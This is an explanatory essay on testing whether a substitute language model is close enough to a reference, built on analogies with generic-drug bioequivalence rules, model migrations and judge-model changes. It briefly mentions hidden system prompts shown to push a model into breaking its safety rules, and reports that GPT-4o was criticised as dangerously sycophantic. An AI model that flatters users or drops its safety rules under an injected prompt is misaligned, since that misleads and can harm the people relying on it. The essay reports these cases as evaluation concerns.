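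This experiment compared questions put to one model, but the same idea applies to comparing two models. If harmless rewordings move the reference model's "yes" rate between 87% and 95%, a customer may not care that a substitute's rate is 90% where the reference's is 87%. The argument is weaker for software that always sends the same wording, because its users never see that variation. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, apply similar reasoning to market research with simulated consumers, where a conclusion may depend on an arbitrary choice of words.

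The result depends on which changes in wording the user thinks matter. Acharyya and colleagues counted "biostatistician" as a harmless rewording of "statistician" but "geneticist" as a real change. Someone studying Fisher's reputation among geneticists might classify these changes differently, and could then reach a different result from the same data.

### Deciding what counts as the same model

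Choosing which server settings to list requires the same kind of judgement. Removing the five penalty settings from TokenRhythm's list raised the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint from 3.5% to 26.9% on short requests. TokenRhythm included these settings because an earlier study by the same researchers found that the developer applies a presence penalty, which discourages the model from reusing words. More data could not settle which list is right, because the auditor has to decide whether Qwen with a penalty is still the product that customers were promised.

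There is a strong case for accepting the penalty, since the developer uses it too, but it is less clear whether to accept added system prompts. One Qwen provider documents that it adds its own system prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged this endpoint in 79% of audits on short requests and 99% on default ones, although the list included a default system prompt. These are false alarms if the customer cares only about the weights, but a system prompt can change the language of an answer, its length, and which requests the model refuses. A list that accepted every added prompt would also accept the hidden prompts in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which encouraged a model to break its safety rules without changing its weights.

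The auditor should choose the list of acceptable configurations to suit the customer's use, and publish it with the result. A company whose software reads the model's output might accept any reasonable temperature but no added system prompt. A researcher who wants to reproduce a benchmark score might accept only the exact settings used for the original score. If the question is only whether a provider runs the advertised weights, the list should be much longer, and the auditor will need more requests to reach the same statistical power.

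Providers could make audits easier by publishing their settings. The auditor could then generate reference responses under those settings alone, without allowing for more than a dozen others. Customers would also learn directly about any added system prompt or sampling penalty and could decide whether it matters to them.

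## Generic drugs: a substitution standard scaled to the reference's own variation

Drug regulators also have to judge substitutes for a reference that varies between uses. A person who takes the same tablet on two different days absorbs different amounts of the drug, so regulators can't require a generic to reproduce the original's blood levels exactly. They require it to be *bioequivalent*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the legal definition in its guidance for makers of generics, *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026). The body must absorb the generic at a rate and to an extent that do not differ significantly from the original's, at the same dose and under similar conditions.

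### The limits of 80% and 125%

In a standard study, each volunteer takes the generic and the original on separate occasions, in random order. Staff usually draw 12 to 18 blood samples for each dose, including one before the volunteer takes it. The samples are used to calculate the drug's peak concentration and the total exposure (the area under the curve of concentration over time). The analyst takes logarithms of both measures and estimates the ratio of the generic's average to the original's. The generic passes if the 90% confidence interval for each ratio lies between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale because 1.25 is 1/0.8.

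According to the FDA's 2022 draft guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, bioequivalence limits are generally based on a clinical judgement that products outside them should not reach the market.

The limits are stricter than they look because the whole interval has to fit inside them. Suppose 24 people each take both products once, and each person's results vary by about 20% from dose to dose. The interval will extend about 10% on either side of the estimate, so the observed ratio has to be between about 88% and 113%.

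Generic drugs are usually tested for equivalence with the two one-sided tests that Singh borrowed for compressed models. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) compared this procedure with the method then in common use. Under that method, a generic passed if a test at the 5% level found no significant difference and the study had an estimated power of at least 80%.

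That method can reject a generic that is close to the reference and accept one that may differ too much. In a very precise study, a harmless difference of 4% could be statistically significant, so the generic would fail even with an interval of 101.5% to 106.6%. In a study of 24 people with just enough power to detect a ratio of 125%, a generic with an observed ratio of 115% would pass, although its interval would reach 131%. A developer who reports "no significant difference" between two language models is using this older method, often without the check on power.

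### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

The standard test, *average bioequivalence*, compares only the averages. A generic whose tablets were sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak could pass it. In 2001, the FDA introduced two approaches that also compare how much the products vary.

*Population bioequivalence* compares the difference between the two products with the difference between two doses of the original. Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_R$ be the averages of the logarithms for the generic (the test product) and the reference, and $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ their variances. The criterion is

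$$\theta=\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2+\sigma_T^2-\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2}$$

If $Y_T$ is a measurement of the generic and $Y_R$ and $Y_R'$ are two separate measurements of the reference, the same quantity gives a ratio of typical differences:

$$\sqrt{\frac{E(Y_T-Y_R)^2}{E(Y_R-Y_R')^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{\theta}{2}+1}$$

A ratio of 1 means the generic differs from the reference no more than the reference differs from itself. The FDA's 2022 draft sets the limit for $\theta$ at 2.089 for laboratory tests, which allows a ratio of about 1.43. If the reference hardly varies, the draft replaces the variance in the denominator with a fixed minimum of 0.01, so that a generic can still meet the standard.

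*Individual bioequivalence* also tests whether the two products match in the same person. If a generic gave half of all patients 25% more of the drug and the other half 20% less, the average ratio would be exactly 100%, but hardly anyone could switch without a change in dose. The individual approach detects this by measuring the variance across people of the difference $\mu_{Tj}-\mu_{Rj}$ for each person $j$, which is 0.05 in this example.

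According to the draft, regulators no longer use individual bioequivalence, and they use the population version mainly for certain laboratory tests. Churn shows the corresponding problem in language models with matching average scores.

### Limits that widen with the reference

Some drugs vary so much that the original would often fail a comparison with itself. The FDA calls a drug highly variable if its measurements in the same person vary by 30% or more, unless small changes in its dose are dangerous. On the logarithmic scale, 30% corresponds to a within-person standard deviation of 0.294.

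Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for both products, and 24 people take each product once. The confidence interval will extend about 0.25 on either side of the estimate, which is more than the limit of ln(1.25), or about 0.22, so even an exact copy would almost always fail.

The remedy begins with a *replicate design*, in which the same person takes the reference more than once. In the four-period version, half the volunteers take test, reference, test, reference, and the other half start with the reference. The difference between a person's measurements after the two reference doses shows how much the reference varies without any substitution. A three-period version repeats only the reference, but needs more volunteers for the same statistical power.

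The FDA's draft then allows the analyst to scale the limit to $\sigma_{WR}$, the reference's within-person standard deviation. The study has to show that

$$\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2}{\sigma_{WR}^2}<\frac{(\ln 1.25)^2}{0.25^2}\approx 0.797$$

This is the same as allowing the ratio of averages to lie between $1.25^{-\sigma_{WR}/0.25}$ and $1.25^{\sigma_{WR}/0.25}$.

| Within-person standard deviation of the reference | Limits on the ratio of averages |
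|---|---|
| Below 0.294 | 80% to 125% (not scaled) |
| 0.30 | 77% to 131% |
| 0.40 | 70% to 143% |
| 0.50 | 64% to 156% |

Suppose that 24 people complete the four-period study, both products have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the observed ratio is 110%. The 90% confidence interval runs from 92% to 131%, so the generic fails the ordinary test. If the true ratio were 110%, a study would need about 95 people to have an 80% chance of passing it. Under the scaled test, the 95% upper confidence bound for $(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2-0.797\,\sigma_{WR}^2$ must not exceed zero. Here the bound is about −0.1, so the generic passes.

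On its own, this rule could allow a generic with a much higher average. In a study of 100 people with the same variation, an observed ratio of 130% would pass. The FDA therefore also requires the observed ratio to lie between 80% and 125%. This requirement is weaker than the ordinary test, which requires the whole confidence interval to fit within that range. A generic whose true ratio was exactly 125% would meet the weaker requirement in about half of all studies.

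For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in dose can cause serious harm, the draft requires a generic to pass both the scaled test and the ordinary one. To ensure that the generic doesn't vary much more than the original, the confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's standard deviation to the original's must also stay below 2.5.

The FDA's final version, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (May 2026), gives more detail on the scaled and population methods. Other regulators widen their limits in different ways. The FDA estimates that a draft international guideline on highly variable drugs will be ready in June 2027.

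### The same comparison for language models

In the analogous test for language models, a prompt corresponds to a patient and a call to the model to a dose. The tester measures how much the reference differs from itself across calls and how much the substitute differs from the reference. The substitute passes if the second difference exceeds the first by no more than a stated amount.

In an invented example, a company uses a language model (the reference) to send each customer email to one of eight departments and wants to switch to a cheaper model. It decides in advance that the cheaper model's choice may differ from the reference's at most 3 percentage points more often than the reference's own choice differs between runs. It then runs 1,000 emails through each model twice.

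| Comparison (invented figures) | Different department chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Reference with reference | 8 |
| Substitute with reference | 10 |
| Substitute with substitute | 9 |

The 2-point excess is inside the margin, but the company also has to allow for sampling error. If the excess has a standard deviation of 24 points from one email to the next, its 95% upper bound is 3.25 points and the substitute fails. With 2,000 emails and the same percentages, the bound would be 2.88 points and the substitute would pass.

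This rule has the same weakness as the population formula, in which a generic's low variance can offset a difference in averages. In the dolphin example, a substitute that always answers "dolphin" would pass easily despite its very different distribution. Its answer differs from the reference's 40% of the time, while two answers from the reference differ from each other 54% of the time, so the excess is −14 points.

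The tester can use the third row of the table to correct the excess, by subtracting the average of the two models' disagreements with themselves from their disagreement with each other. This gives 10 − (8 + 9)/2 = 1.5 points for the emails and 40 − (54 + 0)/2 = 13 points for the model that always answers "dolphin". The corrected excess is half the kernel distance from the audit of Llama endpoints, with a kernel that counts only exact matches. It is zero only if the two models give each answer with the same frequency as each other on every prompt, and it needs its own margin.

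### A margin taken from human annotators

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) already derives a margin from the reference's own variation, though its reference is a group of people. The paper tests whether GPT-4o mini could replace one human in a group that labels text or rates films. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the annotators agree completely and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

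They divided the human annotators into two groups and calculated alpha for each. The margin was the gap between the two alphas, multiplied by a fraction that sets how strict the test is. They then replaced the members of one group with the model, one at a time, and tested whether the average change in alpha was within the margin.

| | Film ratings (MovieLens) | Truth of political statements (PolitiFact) |
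|---|---|---|
| Annotators per group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, humans only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one human replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one human replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed the test for film ratings but failed it for political statements. He et al. suggest that rating films mostly requires familiarity with common opinions, while checking facts depends on knowledge and political judgement. The model also kept to the middle of the scale when rating the political statements.

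The margin was wider for the political statements, where the humans agreed less. It was also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten runs. Random labels lowered alpha there by only 0.008, well within the margin, and came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did, so the test does not measure how good the labels are.

This is partly because of the group's size. He and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one annotator shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators, so almost anyone could join a large enough group without changing its alpha much.

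The p-values are also hard to interpret because He and colleagues estimated alpha on 300 random resamples of the same items and used the number of resamples as the sample size in the test. On the film ratings, the p-values fell as the number of resamples rose. They interpreted this as increased stability, but resampling adds no new information about the model or the annotators. A sounder test would base its sample size on the number of items and people.

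### Where the analogy is weak

Scaling gives the substitute a looser limit when the reference is noisy. There is a good argument for this with drugs, since patients who take a highly variable drug already experience large changes from dose to dose, and regulators approved it with that variation. With a language model, the variation may itself be a fault. If each email belongs to exactly one department, a reference model that chooses two different departments for the same email is wrong at least once.

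A company could also widen the margin on purpose by raising the reference's temperature. If the margin were set at half the rate at which the reference disagrees with itself, it would be 4 points in the email example. Raising the temperature until the reference disagreed with itself on 20% of emails would increase the margin to 10 points.

The drug rules offer some protection against inflated variation in the reference. The FDA accepts scaling only for a measure on which the reference varied widely in the main study, and its 2022 draft tells companies to make sure that extreme values are not the cause. A tester of language models could measure the reference only under the settings that customers use. The tester could also keep the second condition by setting a fixed limit on the average difference in accuracy or refusals, which would not widen with the reference's variation. For tasks where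 small errors are dangerous, the rules for narrow-therapeutic-index drugs are a better guide than the scaled rules for highly variable drugs.

A deeper problem is that a model's response has no single measurement like the concentration of a drug in the blood. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, so if equal amounts reach the blood at the same rate, we can reasonably expect the same effects. Two language models share no ingredient that would justify a similar inference. If they send emails to the same departments, that is little evidence that they write equally good replies.

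Drug trials also choose their subjects more deliberately than most model comparisons choose their prompts. The FDA specifies whom to recruit and under what conditions to test them, although it generally asks for healthy adults, who are not a random sample of the people who will take the drug. If a company has to test the drug with food, the usual meal contains 900 to 1,000 calories, about half of them from fat, because this has the greatest effect on digestion. Most model comparisons use whatever benchmark is available, with no argument that its prompts represent the customer's work or are especially demanding for the substitute.

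The rules on excluding and reporting data are also worth copying. A company may not drop a volunteer's data just because they are statistical outliers, since that person may belong to a small group for whom the two products differ. It can exclude the data only if records made at the time show a breach of protocol. Companies must also submit their failed studies of the same formulation. A developer following these rules would keep the prompts on which the substitute gave strange results and publish every comparison it ran.

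### What it costs to certify closeness

Bioequivalence testing compares one or two numbers per dose. Certifying that two models' whole output distributions are close is a much larger task, which theorists call *tolerant distribution testing*. A tolerant test has to accept any substitute within a small distance of the reference, such as a total variation distance of 0.1, and reject any beyond a larger distance, such as 0.3. This is more demanding than an ordinary test, which only has to distinguish identical distributions from ones that are far apart.

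Suppose there are $k$ possible responses, and the tester can only draw samples from the two models. For fixed distances, the number of samples needed in the worst case to detect inequality grows as $k^{2/3}$. For a tolerant test it grows as $k/\log k$, which is nearly as fast as $k$. If the tester knew the reference's probabilities exactly, the number needed to detect inequality would grow only as about $\sqrt{k}$, but the number needed for a tolerant test would still grow as $k/\log k$.

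The table shows how these formulas grow. It leaves out constant factors, so the figures are rough guides to scale, not sample sizes for an actual test. The last two rows use Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

| Possible responses | To detect inequality | To establish approximate closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| 16 billion (two tokens) | 6.5 million | 700 million |
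| 10⁵¹ (ten tokens) | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁹ |

The gap arises because a difference test can stop once it has good evidence of any discrepancy, whereas a tolerant test has to limit the total of all the discrepancies, including those on responses it has never seen. Consider two pairs of models:

- In the first pair, the models are the reference and substitute of the dolphin example, with a total variation distance of 0.1.
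- In the second pair, each model has 100 equally likely answers, and the two models share none of them. The distance is 1.

The corrected excess is 1 point for both pairs, so counting exact matches could show that the models in each pair differ, but not which pair is close. To find that out, the tester has to see individual answers often enough to learn whether both models give them, which is easy with 100 possible answers and impossible with 10⁴⁹.

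Real models concentrate their probability on far fewer responses than the vocabulary allows, so the worst case is too pessimistic. But long responses still rarely repeat, and a tester can't assume that the unseen ones match. The tester needs some extra structure to make up for the missing data, and token probabilities provide it when they are available.

Otherwise, the tester has to choose features of the response. Reducing each reply to one of eight departments cuts $k$ to eight, which is why a few thousand emails are enough in the invented example. The result covers only the choice of department. A customer who also cares about refusals, length or tone has to measure each one and set a margin for it.

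Some medicines contain particles whose size distribution has several peaks, which one or two summary numbers describe badly. For these, the FDA's draft describes a method based on the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, counting both how much has to move and how far. The analyst averages the size profiles of all the reference samples, measures how far each reference and generic sample is from that average, and uses the population method to compare the two sets of distances.

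This works with a modest number of samples because particle sizes lie on a scale, so two particles of slightly different sizes count as nearly the same. Text has no such natural scale. An embedding can supply one, but only for the differences in meaning it captures.

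## A retired model replaced by its successor

A retired model's successor will certainly have a different output distribution. A difference test is no use here, because with enough samples it would detect a difference for any successor. A customer who has to move to the new model needs to know which differences matter for their product and how large those differences can get before they make it worse.

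*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the software company Verint's move from Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model nearing retirement, to a successor. The product built on it uses a set of supplied documents to answer questions, mostly for call-centre staff helping customers. It handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. Verint faces a migration like this about once a year, and each one affects every product built on the retiring model.

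### Replacing Claude 3 Haiku

Eleven models passed the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Casey and colleagues compared them with Claude 3 Haiku on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from SQuAD, two public question sets, and on 51 internal questions about customer-service documents. (The refusal rates they publish for the internal set fit 94 responses, so that sample was probably larger than stated.)

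They first dropped OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which could not keep to the XML format that the product's software reads. Qwen3-32B had the same problem, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it.

Casey and colleagues used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to judge the answers. It read the source documents and marked each answer correct or incorrect. Because the judge could make mistakes, three people also graded a random sample of 66 answers from HotpotQA, 55 from the internal set and 25 from SQuAD. The SQuAD sample contained too few wrong answers to measure the judge's errors, and Casey and colleagues left SQuAD out of the comparison.

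They then combined the two kinds of grade with a Bayesian method:

1. The human grades give two rates: $a$, how often the judge accepts a correct answer, and $b$, how often it accepts a wrong one. The published counts for the internal set cover 54 answers. The judge accepted 37 of the 40 correct ones and 5 of the 14 wrong ones, which gives estimates of 0.905 for $a$ and 0.375 for $b$. Because the sample is small, the method keeps a whole range of plausible values for each.
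2. The judge grades every answer from both models.
3. The software draws a plausible pair of rates and turns each verdict into a probability that the answer is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad P(\text{correct}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{1-a}{2-a-b}$$

4. It calculates the difference between the two models' average probabilities, allows for sampling error, and repeats the process with new draws. The middle 90% of the results is the interval for the difference in correctness.

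With the estimates above, an accepted answer has a 71% chance of being correct and a rejected answer has a 13% chance. The interval therefore reflects both the small number of questions and the uncertainty about the judge's verdicts, which is an advantage over reporting the judge's raw scores.

However, the formula wrongly assumes that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the judge sees it, whereas the human graders marked 74% of the internal answers correct. This shrinks the estimated differences between models. If the old model were right 80% of the time and the new one 70%, the judge would accept about 80% and 75% of their answers. The formula would turn these rates into 59% and 56%, so a loss of ten points would look like a loss of three. On HotpotQA, where the judge was more accurate, the same loss would look like six points. Dividing the gap in acceptance rates by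 $a-b$ would recover the full ten points.

The shrinkage does not change which model does better, so it does little to undermine the choice Casey and colleagues made. It would be a serious problem, though, in a test meant to show that a loss stays within a margin.

The method also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. Fifty-four answers spread over a dozen configurations are too few to check that.

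The table gives the results for six of the ten configurations that reached this stage. Changes are in percentage points relative to Claude 3 Haiku, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Correctness, internal set | Correctness, HotpotQA | Refusals, internal set (%) | Refusals, HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | 11.7 | 5.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | 4.3 | 8.0 |
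| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | 11.7 | 4.0 |

Casey and colleagues dropped the last three because their intervals included a loss. They also dropped Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was slow. They rejected Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because 7.5% of its internal answers broke the style rules, compared with 2.1% without reasoning. They chose Qwen3-32B without reasoning as the main model because it was cheap and available in every region, and Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve processing files.

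### A measure and a margin for each behaviour

If a company combined all behaviours into one quality score, a gain in one could hide a loss in another. Casey and colleagues saw something like this with Nova 2 Lite. One automatically optimised prompt raised correctness on the internal set by 8.0 points but also raised refusals from 2.1% to 7.5%. The model made fewer mistakes partly because it answered fewer questions. On HotpotQA, the prompt raised refusals from 4.0% to 7.5% and did not detectably change correctness.

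Refusals are hard to score because neither more nor fewer is always better. Casey and colleagues prefer "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, but a product that refuses too many answerable questions is useless. They planned to reject a model only if its refusals increased significantly. Qwen3-32B refused 3.2% of internal questions, where Claude 3 Haiku had refused 11.7%. That is an improvement if the documents contain the answers, but if they don't, the new model may be making answers up.

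Questions paired with the wrong documents would help settle this, because the right response is to refuse. Casey and colleagues created such questions by swapping the documents in half of their examples, but used them only to optimise prompts, not to compare models.

To assess style, their software searched for phrases such as "according to" and counted words. On HotpotQA, the median answer had 108.5 words for Claude 3 Haiku, 49 for Nova 2 Lite and 18 for Nova Pro. All three lengths were acceptable because there was no limit on how much length could change. Staff who read answers aloud to callers might prefer shorter ones or might miss the details.

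Correctness, refusals and length each need a separate margin, in its own units and based on how much a change would matter. Casey and colleagues do not state a margin for any of them.

Requiring a substitute to pass on every behaviour does not increase the risk of accepting a bad one. For example, if the substitute's true difference on refusals exceeds the margin, it can be accepted only if the refusal test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time whatever the other tests show. Each test therefore doesn't need to be stricter when there are more of them. By contrast, false alarms can add up under Kübler and colleagues' rule for compressed models, which needs only one of three tests to find a loss.

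Requiring a substitute to pass every test reduces statistical power. If a good substitute has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that to 80% requires a power of about 96% on each test, which takes roughly 80% more data per test. The loss of power is smaller when the results are positively correlated.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can replace one of the people who label a dataset. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when the test pooled all the human raters. Only one passed when a model had to pass separately in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed in the Latinx group. This could reflect a real mismatch with those raters, or just the greater chance of failing at least one of 13 tests.

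### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A substitute fails an equivalence test if it is better than the reference by more than the margin. A *non-inferiority test* drops that upper limit and keeps only the one-sided test that rules out a loss larger than the margin.

The choice of test makes a large difference to Verint's candidates. With an invented margin of five points on both question sets, and the intervals taken at face value, nine of the ten configurations would pass a non-inferiority test for correctness, and only Nova Micro would fail. None would pass an equivalence test. Qwen3-32B would fail it because it may be far better than the model it would replace.

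Casey and colleagues used a stricter rule than non-inferiority. They kept a model only if its interval excluded any loss, so a candidate effectively had to be shown to be better than Claude 3 Haiku. An exact copy of Claude 3 Haiku would have failed at least 95% of the time. The rule made sense for a company with several clearly better models to choose from, but it does not test whether a substitute is close enough.

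Omar and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of the upper limit. Their test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how much agreement changes. Agreement may fall by at most 10% of the humans' disagreement. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.6 for the humans, their disagreement is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04.

Simulated models that made fewer errors than the human annotators passed the non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time, with 200 items per test. Adding the second limit, with nothing else changed, lowered the pass rate to 3.0%.

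Some of that fall is due to low power. Even with a wider margin of 12.5%, models exactly as accurate as the humans passed the equivalence test only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. An equally accurate model would therefore fail nearly two times in three with 200 items, so a failure alone does not show that a model is distinguishable from a human. Omar and colleagues interpret a failure that way, while allowing that the model may be distinguishable because it is better.

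The case for non-inferiority is simple when everyone agrees on what counts as better. Nobody is harmed if call-centre staff get more correct answers, and a company that rejected a model for being too accurate would keep avoidable errors. Omar and colleagues use non-inferiority as their default because most labelling projects want one good label for each item.

An equivalence test suits behaviour that other people or systems have adapted to. If the old model left 12% of questions unanswered and the company employed specialists to handle them, a successor that left only 3% unanswered would change their work. An equivalence test also suits research in which variation is the object of study. A survey researcher measuring how much people disagree about irony would get a misleading result from a model that makes the labels more consistent. Equivalence is also the safer choice when nobody knows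 which direction of change is better, as with tone or length. The same product can therefore need a non-inferiority test for correctness and equivalence tests for refusals and length.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A company can set margins only for the behaviours it thinks to measure. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the reaction of users who lost GPT-4o without warning. In one Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression, and praised its "warmth and understanding". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring it back.

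OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. According to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*, free users had lost access as soon as GPT-5 arrived. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026.

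A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong would not measure how users relate to a model. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week when GPT-4o first went offline. Over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which cites a report in Wired.

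These posts came from people who chose to write about the loss, so they don't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT users. They also don't measure how much the two models' responses differed. Part of the anger was about losing the model without notice. The posts are good evidence only that some users valued a difference in manner enough to want the old model back.

OpenAI justified the final retirement partly by low usage. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people had noticed the change, since free users could no longer choose GPT-4o by then. Even a large effect on so few users would barely change an average over all users.

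Matching GPT-4o more closely would have had drawbacks. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* that critics called the model dangerously sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users whatever the consequences, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention GPT-4o. A test of overall equivalence would count the removal of that behaviour as a failure. A developer would have to measure warmth separately from agreement with false or harmful claims, then try to reduce the agreement while preserving the warmth. This may be difficult, because some users may have experienced the agreement as warmth.

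The name "GPT-4o" covered more than one output distribution. The Hans India reports that OpenAI kept a version of the model available to developers, but that fans found it less communicative than GPT-4o-latest, the version they wanted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others tried to make their own substitute.

### When the judge changes too

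Tone and helpfulness have no answer key, so companies often use a language model to judge them. Developers replace these judge models as well, and a new one can score the same responses differently.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT*, tested three such replacements. Each judge scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan for each stage before generating any of that stage's scores. They used a small reference set of 48 proposals, called *anchors*, which included 12 sound and 12 flawed ones. They also used a larger pool to check whether the results carried over. The table gives changes in units of the scores' standard deviation, and positive values mean that the new judge is stricter.

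| Judge replaced | Change on anchors | Change on pool | Top 30% of proposals replaced (%) | Of which beyond same-version noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 37 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 39 | 35 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 59 | 14 |

Zhang and Yang wanted to test the common belief that newer judges are harsher. The Qwen result contradicts it, and the evidence that the new Gemma is harsher is weak because its interval on the pool includes zero. Three replacements are too few to show whether newer judges are usually harsher.

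If a company used Qwen 3.5 to judge its old model and Qwen 3.6 to judge the successor, the successor would seem about a third of a standard deviation better even if both models gave the same answers. The company can avoid this by keeping the old model's responses and scoring both sets with the same judge.

The Gemma judges show why a simple correction to the average may not work. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on weak proposals, but 0.43 standard deviations more lenient on strong ones. Adding the same amount to every score would make one of these errors worse.

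Mistral-Small 3.2 is the most worrying judge for an equivalence test. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each one and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. A judge like this would make almost any two models look equivalent, because it would give both the same score nearly every time. Using the same judge for both models does not fix this, so the tester has to include some answers with known defects and confirm that the judge gives them lower scores.

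Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on the anchors before anyone relies on a new judge. The tester first checks whether the scores have collapsed onto one value or no longer separate sound work from flawed work. Either problem makes the judge unusable. If the order of the items has changed more than it does when one version scores them twice, the tester has to rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, recalibrating the scores is enough.

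They set the thresholds for these checks after seeing much of their data, so the audit's success on the original three pairs proves little. Two later pairs were a fairer test. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the audit found that GPT-5.5 was a stricter judge and needed recalibrating, and a run on the larger pool gave the same result. Recalibration cut disagreements about which proposals crossed the cutoff from 33% to 19%. They did not do the larger run for the second pair, which came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

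In Verint's case, the human grades could serve as anchors. Casey and colleagues point out that a company can reuse them to calibrate a new judge on the same question set. The graded answers would have to include enough wrong ones, and a tester would still need to check that the new judge's errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer.

### Margins taken from the data

Zhang and Yang also tried to find out why the scores changed. They gave both versions of a judge the same list of facts about each proposal, but this barely changed the gap between the versions' scores. They report that the data exclude an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more, a figure they calculated from the results as the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval.

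Some margin is always wide enough for two models to count as equivalent. A company that compared two models and got an interval of −9 to +4 points could call them equivalent within nine points. With less data and a wider interval, it could call them equivalent within fifteen. Zhang and Yang therefore describe their figures as "exclusion bounds", not declarations of equivalence. For example, they tested whether notes on a proposal's defects would reduce the gap between the two Mistral judges, and estimated an effect of −0.08 standard deviations. The bound was 0.43, so they treat the result as inconclusive.

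A bound is still useful to a reader who chose a margin beforehand. If that margin was 0.2 standard deviations, the reader could conclude that the effect of the facts was small enough.

### A chain of acceptable replacements

Zhang and Yang add that their bounds do not limit how small effects might build up over repeated generations. The same is true of any equivalence margin, because equivalence within a margin is not transitive. If model B is within two points of model A, and C is within two points of B, then C may be up to four points from A. After $k$ replacements, the guarantee is only

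$$d(M_0,M_k)\le k\,m$$

where $M_0$ is the first model, $M_k$ the latest, $d$ a distance such as total variation, and $m$ the margin.

In the dolphin example, suppose the margin for the frequency of "dolphin" is 15 percentage points, and each new model produces "dolphin" 10 percentage points less often than the last and "whale" 10 points more often. Every replacement is within the margin, but after six replacements the model never produces "dolphin", although the original did 60% of the time.

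Drift is largest when the changes all go in the same direction. If each replacement lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, five will lower it by 7.5 points, which would take about five years at Verint's rate of migration. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the typical net change would be about 3.4 points. A company that always picks the cheapest model that passes is more likely to see steady losses, because it keeps choosing models near the lower limit. Non-inferiority tests allow the same slow decline and put no limit on upward drift.

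ChatGPT's models have changed much more often than once a year. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from the service on the same day as GPT-4o, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as retired on March 11, 2026, less than a month later.

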